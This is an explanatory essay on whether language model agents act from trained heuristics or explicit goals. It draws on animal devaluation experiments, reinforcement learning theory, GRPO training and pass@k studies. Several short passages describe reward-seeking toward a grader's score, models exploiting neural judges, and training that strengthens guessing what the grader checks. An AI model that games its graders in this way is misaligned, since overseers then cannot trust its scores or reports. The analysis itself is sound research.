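# Test-time reasoning and trained heuristics in language model agents

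## Trained dispositions, explicit goals and how to tell them apart

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over several steps. It runs code, searches the web or operates other software, and uses the results to choose its next step. Some of its behavior comes from tendencies the model acquired in training, and some may come from reasoning the model writes out before acting. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside. If an agent books the cheapest of ten flights, it may have compared prices because the user wanted to save money, or it may have a trained tendency to pick the lowest price in any list. The difference shows only when the user mentions that an employer is paying and that an early arrival matters more. An agent that was trying to save the user money will then book a different flight, while one that picks the lowest price by habit will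 book the same one again.

### From predicting words to taking actions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes two ways to change a model's behaviour after pretraining. The first is further training, which changes the weights using either examples of a behaviour or rewards. Rewards are scores on the model's own outputs, and training on them makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, and developers also use it on tasks where the model takes many steps in a software environment and the reward depends on how the whole episode turned out. The second way is to change the context, the text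 given to the model, which can be an instruction, a document, or the running record of an agent's own actions and their results. This leaves the weights unchanged, so its effects don't carry over to a new conversation as the effects of further training do.

Two identical copies of a model can act differently on the same input, because a model draws each word at random from the options that its weights and context allow. One run of an agent is therefore weak evidence about its tendencies, and careful studies repeat it many times.

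A model's chain of thought is the written record of its reasoning. An ordinary chat model produces one when a user asks it to work step by step, while a reasoning model produces one before every answer because its developers trained it to. *Semantic Deception* (2025) makes this distinction between OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes out its steps on request as part of the answer, and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. R1's training combined large-scale reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). DeepSeek then distilled R1's reasoning into smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights by training them on text that R1 had written.

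A model's weights stay fixed while it writes its chain of thought. The reasoning affects later sentences and the eventual action through the context, since each sentence becomes part of the text they depend on.

### Executing adaptations

The contrast between running a trained response and pursuing a goal is older than language models. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" (1992) that organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness. An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. On their view, an animal runs these mechanisms whether or not they help it reproduce today, and it does not need to work out how to leave the most descendants.

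In the essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on Read the Sequences, the artificial intelligence writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses taste buds to illustrate how an evolved trait can persist after it stops serving fitness. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods. In rich countries, calories are now plentiful enough to do harm, and bread lacks micronutrients that leaves and nuts reliably supplied, yet sweet and fatty food tastes as good as ever. If taste tracked fitness, people on a diet of cheeseburgers would gradually come to find lettuce delicious, but they don't. Yudkowsky adds that someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. He makes the same point with a Phillips screwdriver, which does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw because only its designer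 had the goal of turning screws.

Reinforcement learning can be compared to natural selection, with reward in place of reproductive success. It makes whatever the model did before a high score more likely, regardless of why the score was high. This does not require the model to represent the score or the developer's purpose in choosing it. A coding agent that scored well when it ran the tests before submitting its work may keep running them where they no longer check anything.

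A good reply is that reasoning about consequences is itself an adaptation. Natural selection produced the human capacity to imagine an outcome and pick the action that leads to it, just as it produced the taste for sugar, and people execute both adaptations. Similarly, a chess program only carries out instructions, but in doing so it compares future positions and moves towards the better ones. We can describe the program as executing instructions or as seeking good positions, depending on what we want to know about it.

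Some critics take the reply too far by claiming that organisms do maximise expected fitness, but with limited brains and out-of-date expectations. The chess program computes a value for each position and compares the values, whereas few animals represent their number of descendants at all. A theory on which both a parent of six and a person who decides against children are maximising expected fitness also does not predict what either will do. A narrower goal that the person does represent, such as a child's safety or an early night, predicts their behaviour much better.

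Training, like natural selection, leaves a collection of tendencies. One of these may be a tendency to state a goal, predict where each option leads, and act on the prediction. When something triggers that tendency, the agent's behaviour follows the goal. Whether it is triggered still depends on the agent's dispositions, and an agent might plan carefully in a mathematics problem but follow routine in a long office task. Whether behaviour comes from an explicit goal or a trained habit therefore has to be judged for particular actions in particular situations, rather than for the agent as a whole.

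A trained disposition, or heuristic, is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of input, which training has fixed in the weights and which operates whether or not it serves a current goal. An agent explicitly pursues a goal when it chooses an action because it predicts that the action will bring about an outcome it represents, so its choice changes when that outcome or the prediction changes. Writing the word "goal" in a chain of thought does not by itself meet either definition.

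### What devaluation shows about rats

Animals can't report their reasons, so psychologists test whether an action depends on its outcome by changing the outcome and leaving the action alone. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of how brains and machines predict the future, traces this method to studies by Adams and Dickinson from 1981 onwards. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and checks whether it still presses the lever when no food arrives. The rat should press less if it was pressing to get the food, but carry on if it was pressing out of habit, because the habit doesn't depend on how much it wants the food.

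The details of the procedure guard against simpler explanations. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes a recent experiment with two foods. Rats got one food for 15 minutes, immediately followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which gives them an aversion to what they have just eaten. On alternate days they got the other food, followed by harmless saline. The experimenters ran five of these two-day cycles, the last four in the test chambers with the levers withdrawn, so each rat could learn that one food had turned bad without learning anything new about pressing the levers.

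Testing without food matters just as much. *Stimulus control of habits* compares rats that had acquired an aversion to sucrose pellets with rats that had not. When pressing the lever produced no pellets, the two groups pressed about equally, which is a sign of habit. Once the lever delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others. They had disliked the pellets all along, but the dislike reduced their pressing only after they had pressed and received pellets again.

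Carvalho and colleagues report that behaviour tends to stay sensitive to the change after moderate training and on complex tasks, and tends to become habitual after extensive training. But more training may not always produce more habit. Schulz and Scheuber point out that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by training them far beyond what the task required, and failed each time.

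### Cached values and predicted outcomes

Reinforcement learning theory describes both patterns as computations. A model-free controller stores one number for each action, a running estimate of how well that action has paid, and picks the action with the highest number. It keeps no record of what the action leads to. After each try it moves the stored value $Q$ a little towards the reward $r$ it received:

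$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(r - Q)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. (When several steps remain, $r$ also includes the discounted value of the best action at the next step.) A model-based controller instead stores estimates of where each action leads and what each place is worth, and calculates an action's value when it has to choose.

Suppose an agent can go left, which has a stored value of 8, or right, which has a stored value of 5, and the outcome on the left then becomes worthless. With a learning rate of 0.1, each failure on the left multiplies its stored value by 0.9, giving 7.2, 6.5, 5.8, 5.2 and 4.7. An agent that relies on cached values therefore goes left five times before the value drops below 5 and it turns right. A planner that is given information about the change sets the value of left to 0, compares that with 5, and goes right on its next choice.

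The number of failures the cached agent needs before it switches depends on its learning rate. At a rate of 0.5 it would need one instead of five, because the value of going left would drop from 8 to 4. A cached agent can therefore also recover quickly after failures, but its first choice after being told about the change, before any failure, distinguishes it from the planner. If the experimenter tells both agents about the change and then gives no feedback, the planner switches and the cached agent keeps going left forever.

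Looking up a cached value takes almost no computation, whereas planning everything takes a great deal because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. But caching makes an agent less flexible. When a road closes, a planner corrects one entry in its map, while a caching agent has to relearn every stored value that depended on the road. Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the brain runs both controllers and uses whichever has the less uncertain estimate. That would explain the effect of long training, which gives the cached values time to settle.

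A third kind of agent makes a single test insufficient. The successor representation stores, for each starting point $s$, how often the agent can expect to visit every later state $s'$, with distant visits counting for less. Calling that number $M(s,s')$ and the reward in a state $R(s')$, the value of the starting point is

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

The agent caches which states each state leads to and looks up what those states are worth. In a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, which Carvalho and colleagues explain in detail, people learned two short paths. Starting point 1 led through a middle state to $10, and starting point 2 led through another middle state to $1. The participants then relearned only the second half of each path. For some, the two end states swapped rewards, while for others, the middle states swapped destinations. In both cases, starting point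 2 became the better choice, although nobody had visited either starting point since the change.

A planner handles both the swapped rewards and the swapped destinations correctly, while an agent that relies on cached values gets both wrong. An agent with a successor representation stores predictions of which states it will visit. It gets the swapped rewards right because it multiplies those predictions by the new amounts, but it gets the swapped destinations wrong because it still predicts that starting point 1 leads to the state with $10. The human participants managed both but did better with the swapped rewards, which suggests that they combined planning with stored predictions.

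A language model agent could have the same gap. If it is told that nobody needs a backup any more, it might rightly stop making one, but still run a copying command that deletes the files after an update. An agent that passes a test on what outcomes are worth may therefore still fail to keep track of what its actions do.

### The two-step task and its history with language models

The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, became the standard way to measure the mixture in people. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) presents a version in which a player chooses between spaceships to planet X and planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet with probability 0.7 and the other planet with probability 0.3. On arrival, the player trades with one of two aliens and gets either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts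 slowly over the game, so the player always has something to learn.

We can tell a model-free learner from a planner by what it does after a rare flight. Suppose the player boards the ship that usually goes to X, lands on Y by chance, and finds treasure there. A model-free learner boards the same ship again because that choice was rewarded. A planner switches to the other ship because it is more likely to reach Y, where the treasure is. People's choices show a mix of both strategies.

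Binz and Schulz had GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, play 200 simulated games of 20 rounds each. After a rare flight, GPT-3 became less likely to choose the same ship if it had found treasure and more likely to if it had found junk, as a planner would. But on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong, it gave the intuitive answer every time. Binz and Schulz concluded that the evidence for deliberate reasoning in GPT-3 was mixed.

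Two years later, *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) included the task in a battery of seven psychology experiments for 35 language models. Larger models behaved more like planners, and GPT-4 did so more than the average human. The amount of training text made no clear difference. The researchers also instructed five of the models to reason before choosing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the measure of planning by about 65 per cent on average, and asking the model to step back and name the relevant principles first raised it by about 119 per cent. The instructions did not change the models' weights, so the extra planning came from the instructions and the text the models generated in response. Coda-Forno and colleagues call the analysis an initial observation. Developers have since replaced all these models, and none of them was a reasoning model in the present sense.

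The results prove less than they seemed to, partly because of the task. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look like planning under certain conditions. For example, a player can have a fixed habit of taking the ship that usually goes to Y whenever treasure last turned up on Y. This player predicts nothing but still switches ships after a rare flight that happens to find treasure. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a remedy in which the two ships occasionally swap their usual destinations, so the habit sends the player the wrong way while a planner adjusts. The original game also gives players little reason to plan, since planning did not earn a higher score in the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*

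Another concern with language models is that a published test may be in their training data. Binz and Schulz had seen signs of this in their written puzzles. GPT-3 solved a famous card problem when the cards came in the usual order, A, K, 4, 7, but failed when they came as 4, 7, A, K. This was part of the reason they turned to games like the two-step task, where a program generates each game afresh. Fresh numbers help, but a model may still have read about the rules, the right strategy and the typical human result, which are all in the literature.

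Newer models may have been trained on the games themselves. Psych-101, a dataset that turns 160 psychology experiments into plain text, contains two versions of the two-step task. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) counts 51,500 choices from 206 people in one and 40,000 from 100 people in the other. The dataset's makers used it to train Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) then gave a description of the task to other language models with no special training, and found that they matched human choices about as well as Centaur did. They conclude that behaviour that fits a human pattern does not show what mechanism produced it. The argument applies equally to the planner's pattern in GPT-3.

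Schulz and Scheuber recommend paraphrased or entirely new test items as a check. They also sketch a devaluation experiment for language model agents. One copy of an agent trains briefly on a rewarded response, and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by telling the agent or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment, and tests both copies without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber warn that a model could reproduce the expected result because textbooks describe how habits form. To check for this, they would give another copy a description of the training history but no training. If that copy behaves in the same way, the experiment can't show whether the trained copies formed a habit or reproduced a description of one.

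### Four signatures

No single experiment can establish whether an agent's behavior comes from a trained disposition or an explicit goal, so it makes sense to look for several signs that can fail independently. The table lists four signs and what each explanation predicts for them.

| Signature | What the test changes | A trained disposition predicts | An explicit goal predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
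| Response to outcome revaluation | What an outcome is worth, or what the agent believes it is worth | The old action continues until retraining or repeated failure wears it down | The first choice after the news is already different |
| Full and steady use of abilities | Whether a goal calls for abilities the agent has shown elsewhere | Abilities appear where the task looks like training, and lapse or vary elsewhere | The agent uses what it can do whenever that helps, on every attempt |
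| Adaptation to changed rules or conditions | Which actions work, or where they lead | Perseveration: the agent repeats a response after feedback has shown that it fails | The agent revises its prediction and finds another way |
| Exploitation of new opportunities | Whether there is a better route that training did not contain | The agent keeps to the familiar route | The agent takes the new route once it predicts a better result |

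Each test in the table can mislead in a different way. In revaluation tests, a language model usually learns about the change in value through text, and it may have a trained tendency to drop whatever a message calls worthless. A fairer test makes the agent infer that something has lost its value. For example, the agent learns that the client has moved to Berlin and has to realise that the train tickets to Paris are now useless.

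Schulz and Scheuber distinguish what a machine can do when the situation calls for it from what it does while those abilities are intact, and the two need separate measurements. An agent that never checks its work may lack the skill or may not use it, and we can tell which only by testing its ability to check separately. Consistent effort across attempts is informative because an agent with a fixed goal has no reason to try hard on one attempt and try less on the next, although randomness in word choice will always cause some variation.

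Failure to adapt is similarly ambiguous, since an agent may persist because it never noticed the change or because it could not work out the new rule. Card-sorting tests, in which the sorting rule changes without warning, are meant to rule out these explanations by giving clear feedback after every card. Persistence also differs a great deal between models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports results from a game in which people are known to stick with a goal long after a better one has become available. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people do, while persistence in other models ranged from extremely low to extremely high.

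How an agent responds to new opportunities is the most striking evidence of an explicit goal, and perhaps the hardest to interpret. An agent that finds an unforeseen shortcut has done more than repeat a familiar sequence of actions. But a model that earned reward for shortcuts in many training environments may have a general tendency to look for them, regardless of the task's purpose. The outcome it pursues may also differ from the user's, such as the score it expects from the grader, the program or model that rates its output. Conditioning behaviour on that expected score is known as reward-seeking.

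The evidence can also conflict within a single agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigating grid mazes. Its behaviour varied systematically with the difficulty of the maze and hardly at all with changes irrelevant to the goal, as one would expect of an agent trying to reach a goal. Yet objects that looked like goals but had no bearing on the task still biased its behaviour. This is unsurprising on the layered view, since a trained attraction to goal-like things can operate alongside real planning.

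### Training and deliberation

Reasoning could make agents more goal-directed through reinforcement learning on reasoning, which changes the weights, or through longer deliberation at the moment of action, which changes only the text in the context. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary chat model usually can't show which of these made the difference, because the models usually differ in both, and in much else about how their developers built them. The labels are also unreliable. *Semantic Deception* notes that DeepSeek's V3, which is not a reasoning model, still writes out its reasoning in its answers.

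Cleaner comparisons vary either deliberation or training and hold the other fixed. Researchers isolate deliberation by changing a single model's reasoning effort, a setting that makes it deliberate less or more, or by changing the prompt, as Coda-Forno and colleagues did. They isolate training by comparing copies of one model from before and after reinforcement learning, with both deliberating for the same length. The full design tests both copies at two levels of deliberation, giving four conditions.

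Suppose the experimenters run the left-and-right test in all four conditions and tell the agents that the left outcome is worthless. If both copies still go left when they have to answer at once, and only the copy with reinforcement learning goes right after a long chain of thought, then training has improved the use of deliberation, but the old tendency remains and the agent would fall back on it when short of time. If the copy with reinforcement learning goes right even with no time to write, training has changed the immediate response. This could be planning inside the network or a new and better habit, and the experimenters would have to change the outcomes again to find out which. If both copies go right after long deliberation and left without it, the extra text accounts for the switch and reinforcement learning adds nothing on this test.

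Training also affects how much a model deliberates, so holding length constant can hide part of what training does in ordinary use. If a reasoning model writes ten times as much as its predecessor, the added length may explain its better choices, and a comparison at equal length would miss that. Comparisons with and without length held constant are both useful, as long as researchers state which one they used. Distilled models provide another check because they learn to write long chains of thought from R1's examples. If a distilled model responds to a change in outcomes as well as R1 does, it learned to do so by imitation, without itself being rewarded for getting the outcome right.

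## What reinforcement learning on reasoning changes

Most reinforcement learning on reasoning rewards a model for its final answer and does not score the reasoning itself. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, this way from a pretrained model, without worked examples to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its results and tried alternative solutions. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new ways to reason or makes it use the ones it already had. If it mostly does the latter, a reasoning model differs from the model it was trained from mainly in its habits, such as reasoning at length before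 it answers.

### One training step

A training step starts with questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several separate attempts at each question. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each. A program scored every attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the attempts because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in large training runs.

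The scores then determine each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the other attempts at the same question. R1-Zero's training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

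If two of eight attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it gives advantages of about +1.62 and −0.54.

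Training then changes the weights to make every token (a word or part of a word) in the two right attempts more likely and every token in the six wrong attempts less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger change. GRPO also limits how far a single update can usefully shift a token's probability and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

A success has more effect when it is rare. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven succeed, each gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. Training can't reward a strategy that never appears in the attempts, even if it would have worked well.

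All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage. When an attempt is right, training therefore strengthens a false start or a needless restatement of the question as much as the substitution that solved the problem. It likewise weakens every step of a wrong attempt, even if nine of the ten steps were sound.

Some of this evens out over many attempts. In the example, a habit that appears in all eight attempts gains 2 × 1.73 and loses 6 × 0.58, which cancel. But a useless habit that appears in both right attempts and only one wrong one has a large net gain. Training also has no tendency to remove a harmless habit that is equally common in right and wrong attempts. R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a separate reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the model perform slightly worse.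 Training will also strengthen guessing what the grader checks if such guessing tends to accompany high scores.

Scoring each step of the reasoning gives more precise feedback. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this, and on the two benchmarks tested it worked better than scoring only the outcome. But it requires a model trained to score unfinished reasoning, and DeepSeek did not use such models to train R1 on reasoning tasks.

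When reinforcement learning rewards only the outcome, it makes a model more likely to predict where a step will lead if these predictions tend to precede right answers. It also makes the model more likely to use a memorised routine that produces right answers just as often.

### What many attempts reveal

A model's score can rise because it solves problems that used to be beyond it, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to get right only occasionally. Researchers use pass@k to tell these apart. It is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The usual estimate for one problem comes from generating $n$ attempts, counting the $c$ right ones, and calculating the chance that a random $k$ of them include a right one:

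$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves the first in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 80 per cent of attempts and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises from 6 to 40 per cent. But given 128 attempts, the untrained model would almost certainly solve the first problem and would have a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, for a pass@128 of about 96 per cent. Training lowers that to 50 per cent because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

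Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their starting models when each had one attempt or a few, but that the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. This pattern held across several model families in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. The starting model could also solve nearly every AIME problem that the trained model could solve.

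Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts at the hardest problems by hand, because lucky guesses might explain such a result. Some of 128 wrong chains of thought may end in the right number by accident. The starting model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and for 24 of them at least one of its chains of thought was sound. The trend was the same on programming tasks, which leave little room for luck because an answer has to pass every test. *DeepSeekMath* had reported an early hint of this when it found that reinforcement learning improved the model's majority vote over many attempts but not its pass@k.

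This is good evidence that the training made existing solutions more likely and some rarer ones less likely. It is weaker evidence that every solution was already in the starting model. To support that second claim, Yue and colleagues measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the starting model. They were as probable as the answers the starting model tends to write itself, but the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers each.

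Pass@k is also a poor guide to how an agent will normally act. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file usually gets one try, with no checker to pick the best of 128 attempts. If training raises the share of attempts in which a model checks its work from 1% to 90%, its behaviour changes greatly, even though it could already check its work before training.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a model outperform the one it started from. Sampling 32 attempts per question instead of 8 during training helped a little, but the trained model still fell behind. They suggest that better exploration or training over many turns in an environment might help more. Fixed maths problems can't show whether that kind of training would also narrow the adaptation gap, which is the success an agent loses when its environment changes without warning.

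### Learning when to use a skill

If the skills are already in the weights, prompting or tools should bring some of them out without changing the weights. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four ordinary chat models, comparing each with a reasoning model from the same developer. The chat models could write and run Python programs over up to ten turns, seeing the results before continuing. They could use code to search through possibilities or check a draft, or work only in plain language.

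The chat models also received two worked examples that they had produced themselves. For each type of task, a model made six attempts at each of five practice problems. Zhang and colleagues then tested which of the better attempts, shown as an example, most helped the model with the other practice problems. They kept the two most helpful attempts, each from a different problem. The procedure cost less than $25 per model.

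The table gives the average scores of the four pairs. The scores are percentages of problems solved, except on the creativity task, where the score measures how different in meaning the chosen words are.

| Task | Chat model reasoning step by step | Chat model with code and examples | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 35.2 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Collie: writing under constraints | 26.5 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
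| MuSR: reasoning about a story | 56.2 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Creativity: choosing unrelated words | 76.1 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Typos: correcting a text | 52.3 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Countdown: reaching a number by arithmetic | 39.7 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| AIME: competition maths | 35.0 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Zebra: logic puzzles | 51.2 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Average | 46.6 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

With code and examples, the chat models beat the reasoning models on six of the eight tasks and tied on logic puzzles, but they fell far behind on competition maths. Three of the four chat models did better overall than their reasoning counterparts, the exception being Qwen3. Neither code nor examples was enough alone. DeepSeek's V3 averaged about 45 per cent with plain step-by-step reasoning, about 50 with either examples or code, and 70 with both.

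The comparison is uneven because the reasoning models got neither the code tools nor the examples. A weaker model with code tools may beat a stronger one without them, since a program can try every combination and the model could not do that on its own. The experiment shows that the chat models could already plan a search, notice errors and revise a draft, and that a change of context was enough to make them do it, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds to the weights.

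Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, addressed that more directly by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their starting models. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds. For each kind they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the starting model more likely to write that kind of sentence when added to its internal activity. The starting model then solved maths problems, and wherever it and the reasoning model disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's internal activity determined which vector to add.

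For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between the starting model and the reasoning model while steering only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. The gain depended on using the right kind of step at the right moment. Choosing the kind of step at random cut the share of the gap closed to between 20 and 28 per cent in the two models checked, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the starting model.

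For distilled models, which had learned to reason by copying R1's text, the hybrid closed much less of the gap, only 11 per cent on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already had, while imitation can teach it new ones. Yue and colleagues reached a similar view of imitation from different evidence. In their tests, a distilled model with 7 billion weights stayed ahead of its starting model however many attempts each had.

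The hybrid takes more than timing from the reasoning model, however. The vectors and the small network that sets their strength are both trained on the reasoning model's next tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may simply work less well for distilled models. With the largest model trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed 94 per cent of the gap on GSM8K but only 60 and 49 per cent on two harder sets of problems. Something other than better timing may account for the rest of the gap, and it would matter more on harder problems.

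Venhoff and colleagues call the learned timing a heuristic. The term fits, because training gives the model a tendency to check, backtrack or set a subgoal when the input looks a certain way.

### Building new skills from old ones

A model could also combine familiar steps into solutions that its starting model would almost never write. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the starting model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem in about six of every million attempts, so even pass@1024 will be close to zero. If training raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem about 60 per cent of the time.

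Training on the ten-step problem alone wouldn't achieve this. Only about one in 10,000 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, and in all the others every advantage would be zero. But the model would solve two-step problems 9 per cent of the time, so about 78 per cent of groups would contain a success. It could practise the steps on short problems and move on to longer ones as it improved.

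This is the best reply to Yue and colleagues. Training that makes existing steps more likely could still greatly expand what the model can do with them, provided the problems get harder as the model improves. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) claims such a gain from prolonged training, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims one from a curriculum, a planned order of problems. The decisive evidence would be a problem that the starting model fails in thousands of attempts and the trained model solves regularly, using steps that the starting model can carry out individually.

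Results also depend on what a model could do before reinforcement learning began. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models from scratch on two puzzles, Countdown and Sudoku, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Some models learned from complete records of a program's search, including its dead ends, while others learned only from correct solutions. In Countdown, where the player combines four numbers to reach a target, the search-trained models closely copied the program's search, including its inefficiencies. Given the same amount of computation, they did worse than the solution-trained models, which could make many separate attempts. In Sudoku, the search-trained models did better.

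Qin and colleagues then trained both kinds with GRPO. The models that had learned to backtrack improved a great deal, finding more effective ways to search that were absent from the records they had copied. The models that had learned only correct solutions became more accurate on a single attempt but gained less from repeated attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. So the same algorithm can widen one model's search and narrow another's, at least in small models (up to 38 million weights) that could do nothing but their puzzle.

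### Forks in the road

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that trained models lose rare solutions partly because of their training examples. Coverage here means the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. Most explanations attribute the loss to the reinforcement learning algorithm, but models that learn purely by imitation show it too. They attribute the examples' effect to points in worked solutions where the writer chose one of several reasonable paths without saying why. A model that imitates the solution has to learn the choice without the reason, and may rely on an irrelevant detail that happened to accompany it.

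They tested this with a puzzle that defines a chain of variables, such as $n = 10$ and $m = n + 12$, and asks for the value of the last one, the target. A second chain starts from the same variable but doesn't lead to the target. A solution that works forwards must therefore begin by choosing a chain, while one that works backwards from the target doesn't have to choose. They trained two small models on 6,400 solutions of one type or the other. With backward solutions, both models became nearly perfect and stayed so. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for larger $k$ rose at first and then fell.

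The models trained on forward solutions assigned very high probability to their first choice whether it was right or wrong, and listing the definitions in a different order could change that choice. Nguyen and colleagues then added a sentence to each forward solution explaining which chain led to the target, and the loss disappeared. After 16 passes through the data, the better of the two models solved 93 per cent of the puzzles in one attempt and 100 per cent, after rounding, within 32. When they applied GRPO to models first trained briefly on one type of solution, coverage again shrank only with the forward type.

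At the start of every chain of thought, a model faces a similar choice between working straight through and repeatedly going back to check. DeepSeek's distilled models learned from both direct answers by V3 and backtracking ones by R1. Nguyen and colleagues found that these models chose between the two approaches based on irrelevant features of the wording rather than the structure of the problem. The first word of the chain of thought then largely determined which approach the model took. When the researchers made a model begin with "Okay", it usually backtracked and wrote much more, whereas "To" led to shorter, more direct reasoning. On four maths benchmarks, the choice of opening changed accuracy by up to 20 per cent and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

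The effect was larger on counterfactual arithmetic, which changes a familiar rule. One question asks for 66 + 50 in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6. With no required opening, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters worked straight through, mishandled the carried digit and answered 116. When it had to start with "Okay", it converted the numbers to decimal, checked the sum in two ways and correctly answered 146. On such questions, an opening that triggered backtracking raised accuracy by up to 60 per cent.

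More reasoning sometimes made answers worse. Asked for the capital of Greece, a smaller distilled model answered Athens in one sentence when its response started with "The". When its response started with "Okay", it went back and forth at length between two cities and settled on Thessaloniki. By default, the models tended to reason too long about capitals and too briefly about unfamiliar arithmetic.

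Nguyen and colleagues also recovered some of the coverage that two other models had lost through imitation. They started each attempt with a word drawn from the eight most likely first words, which improved pass@k without retraining. For moderate numbers of attempts, this generally worked better than making every word choice more random. The models could therefore still produce at least some of the missing solutions, but they had stopped choosing the openings that led to them.

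### Is the decision to deliberate a heuristic?

In the distilled models, the decision to start reasoning appears to be a response to a cue. A model that weighed the benefits of further reasoning would spend more effort on a base 7 problem than on naming the capital of Greece. These models did roughly the opposite, and a word with no bearing on the problem could reverse whether they reasoned. This matters for interpreting long chains of thought in general, because the reasoning may involve real predictions about what will work even when a cue triggered it.

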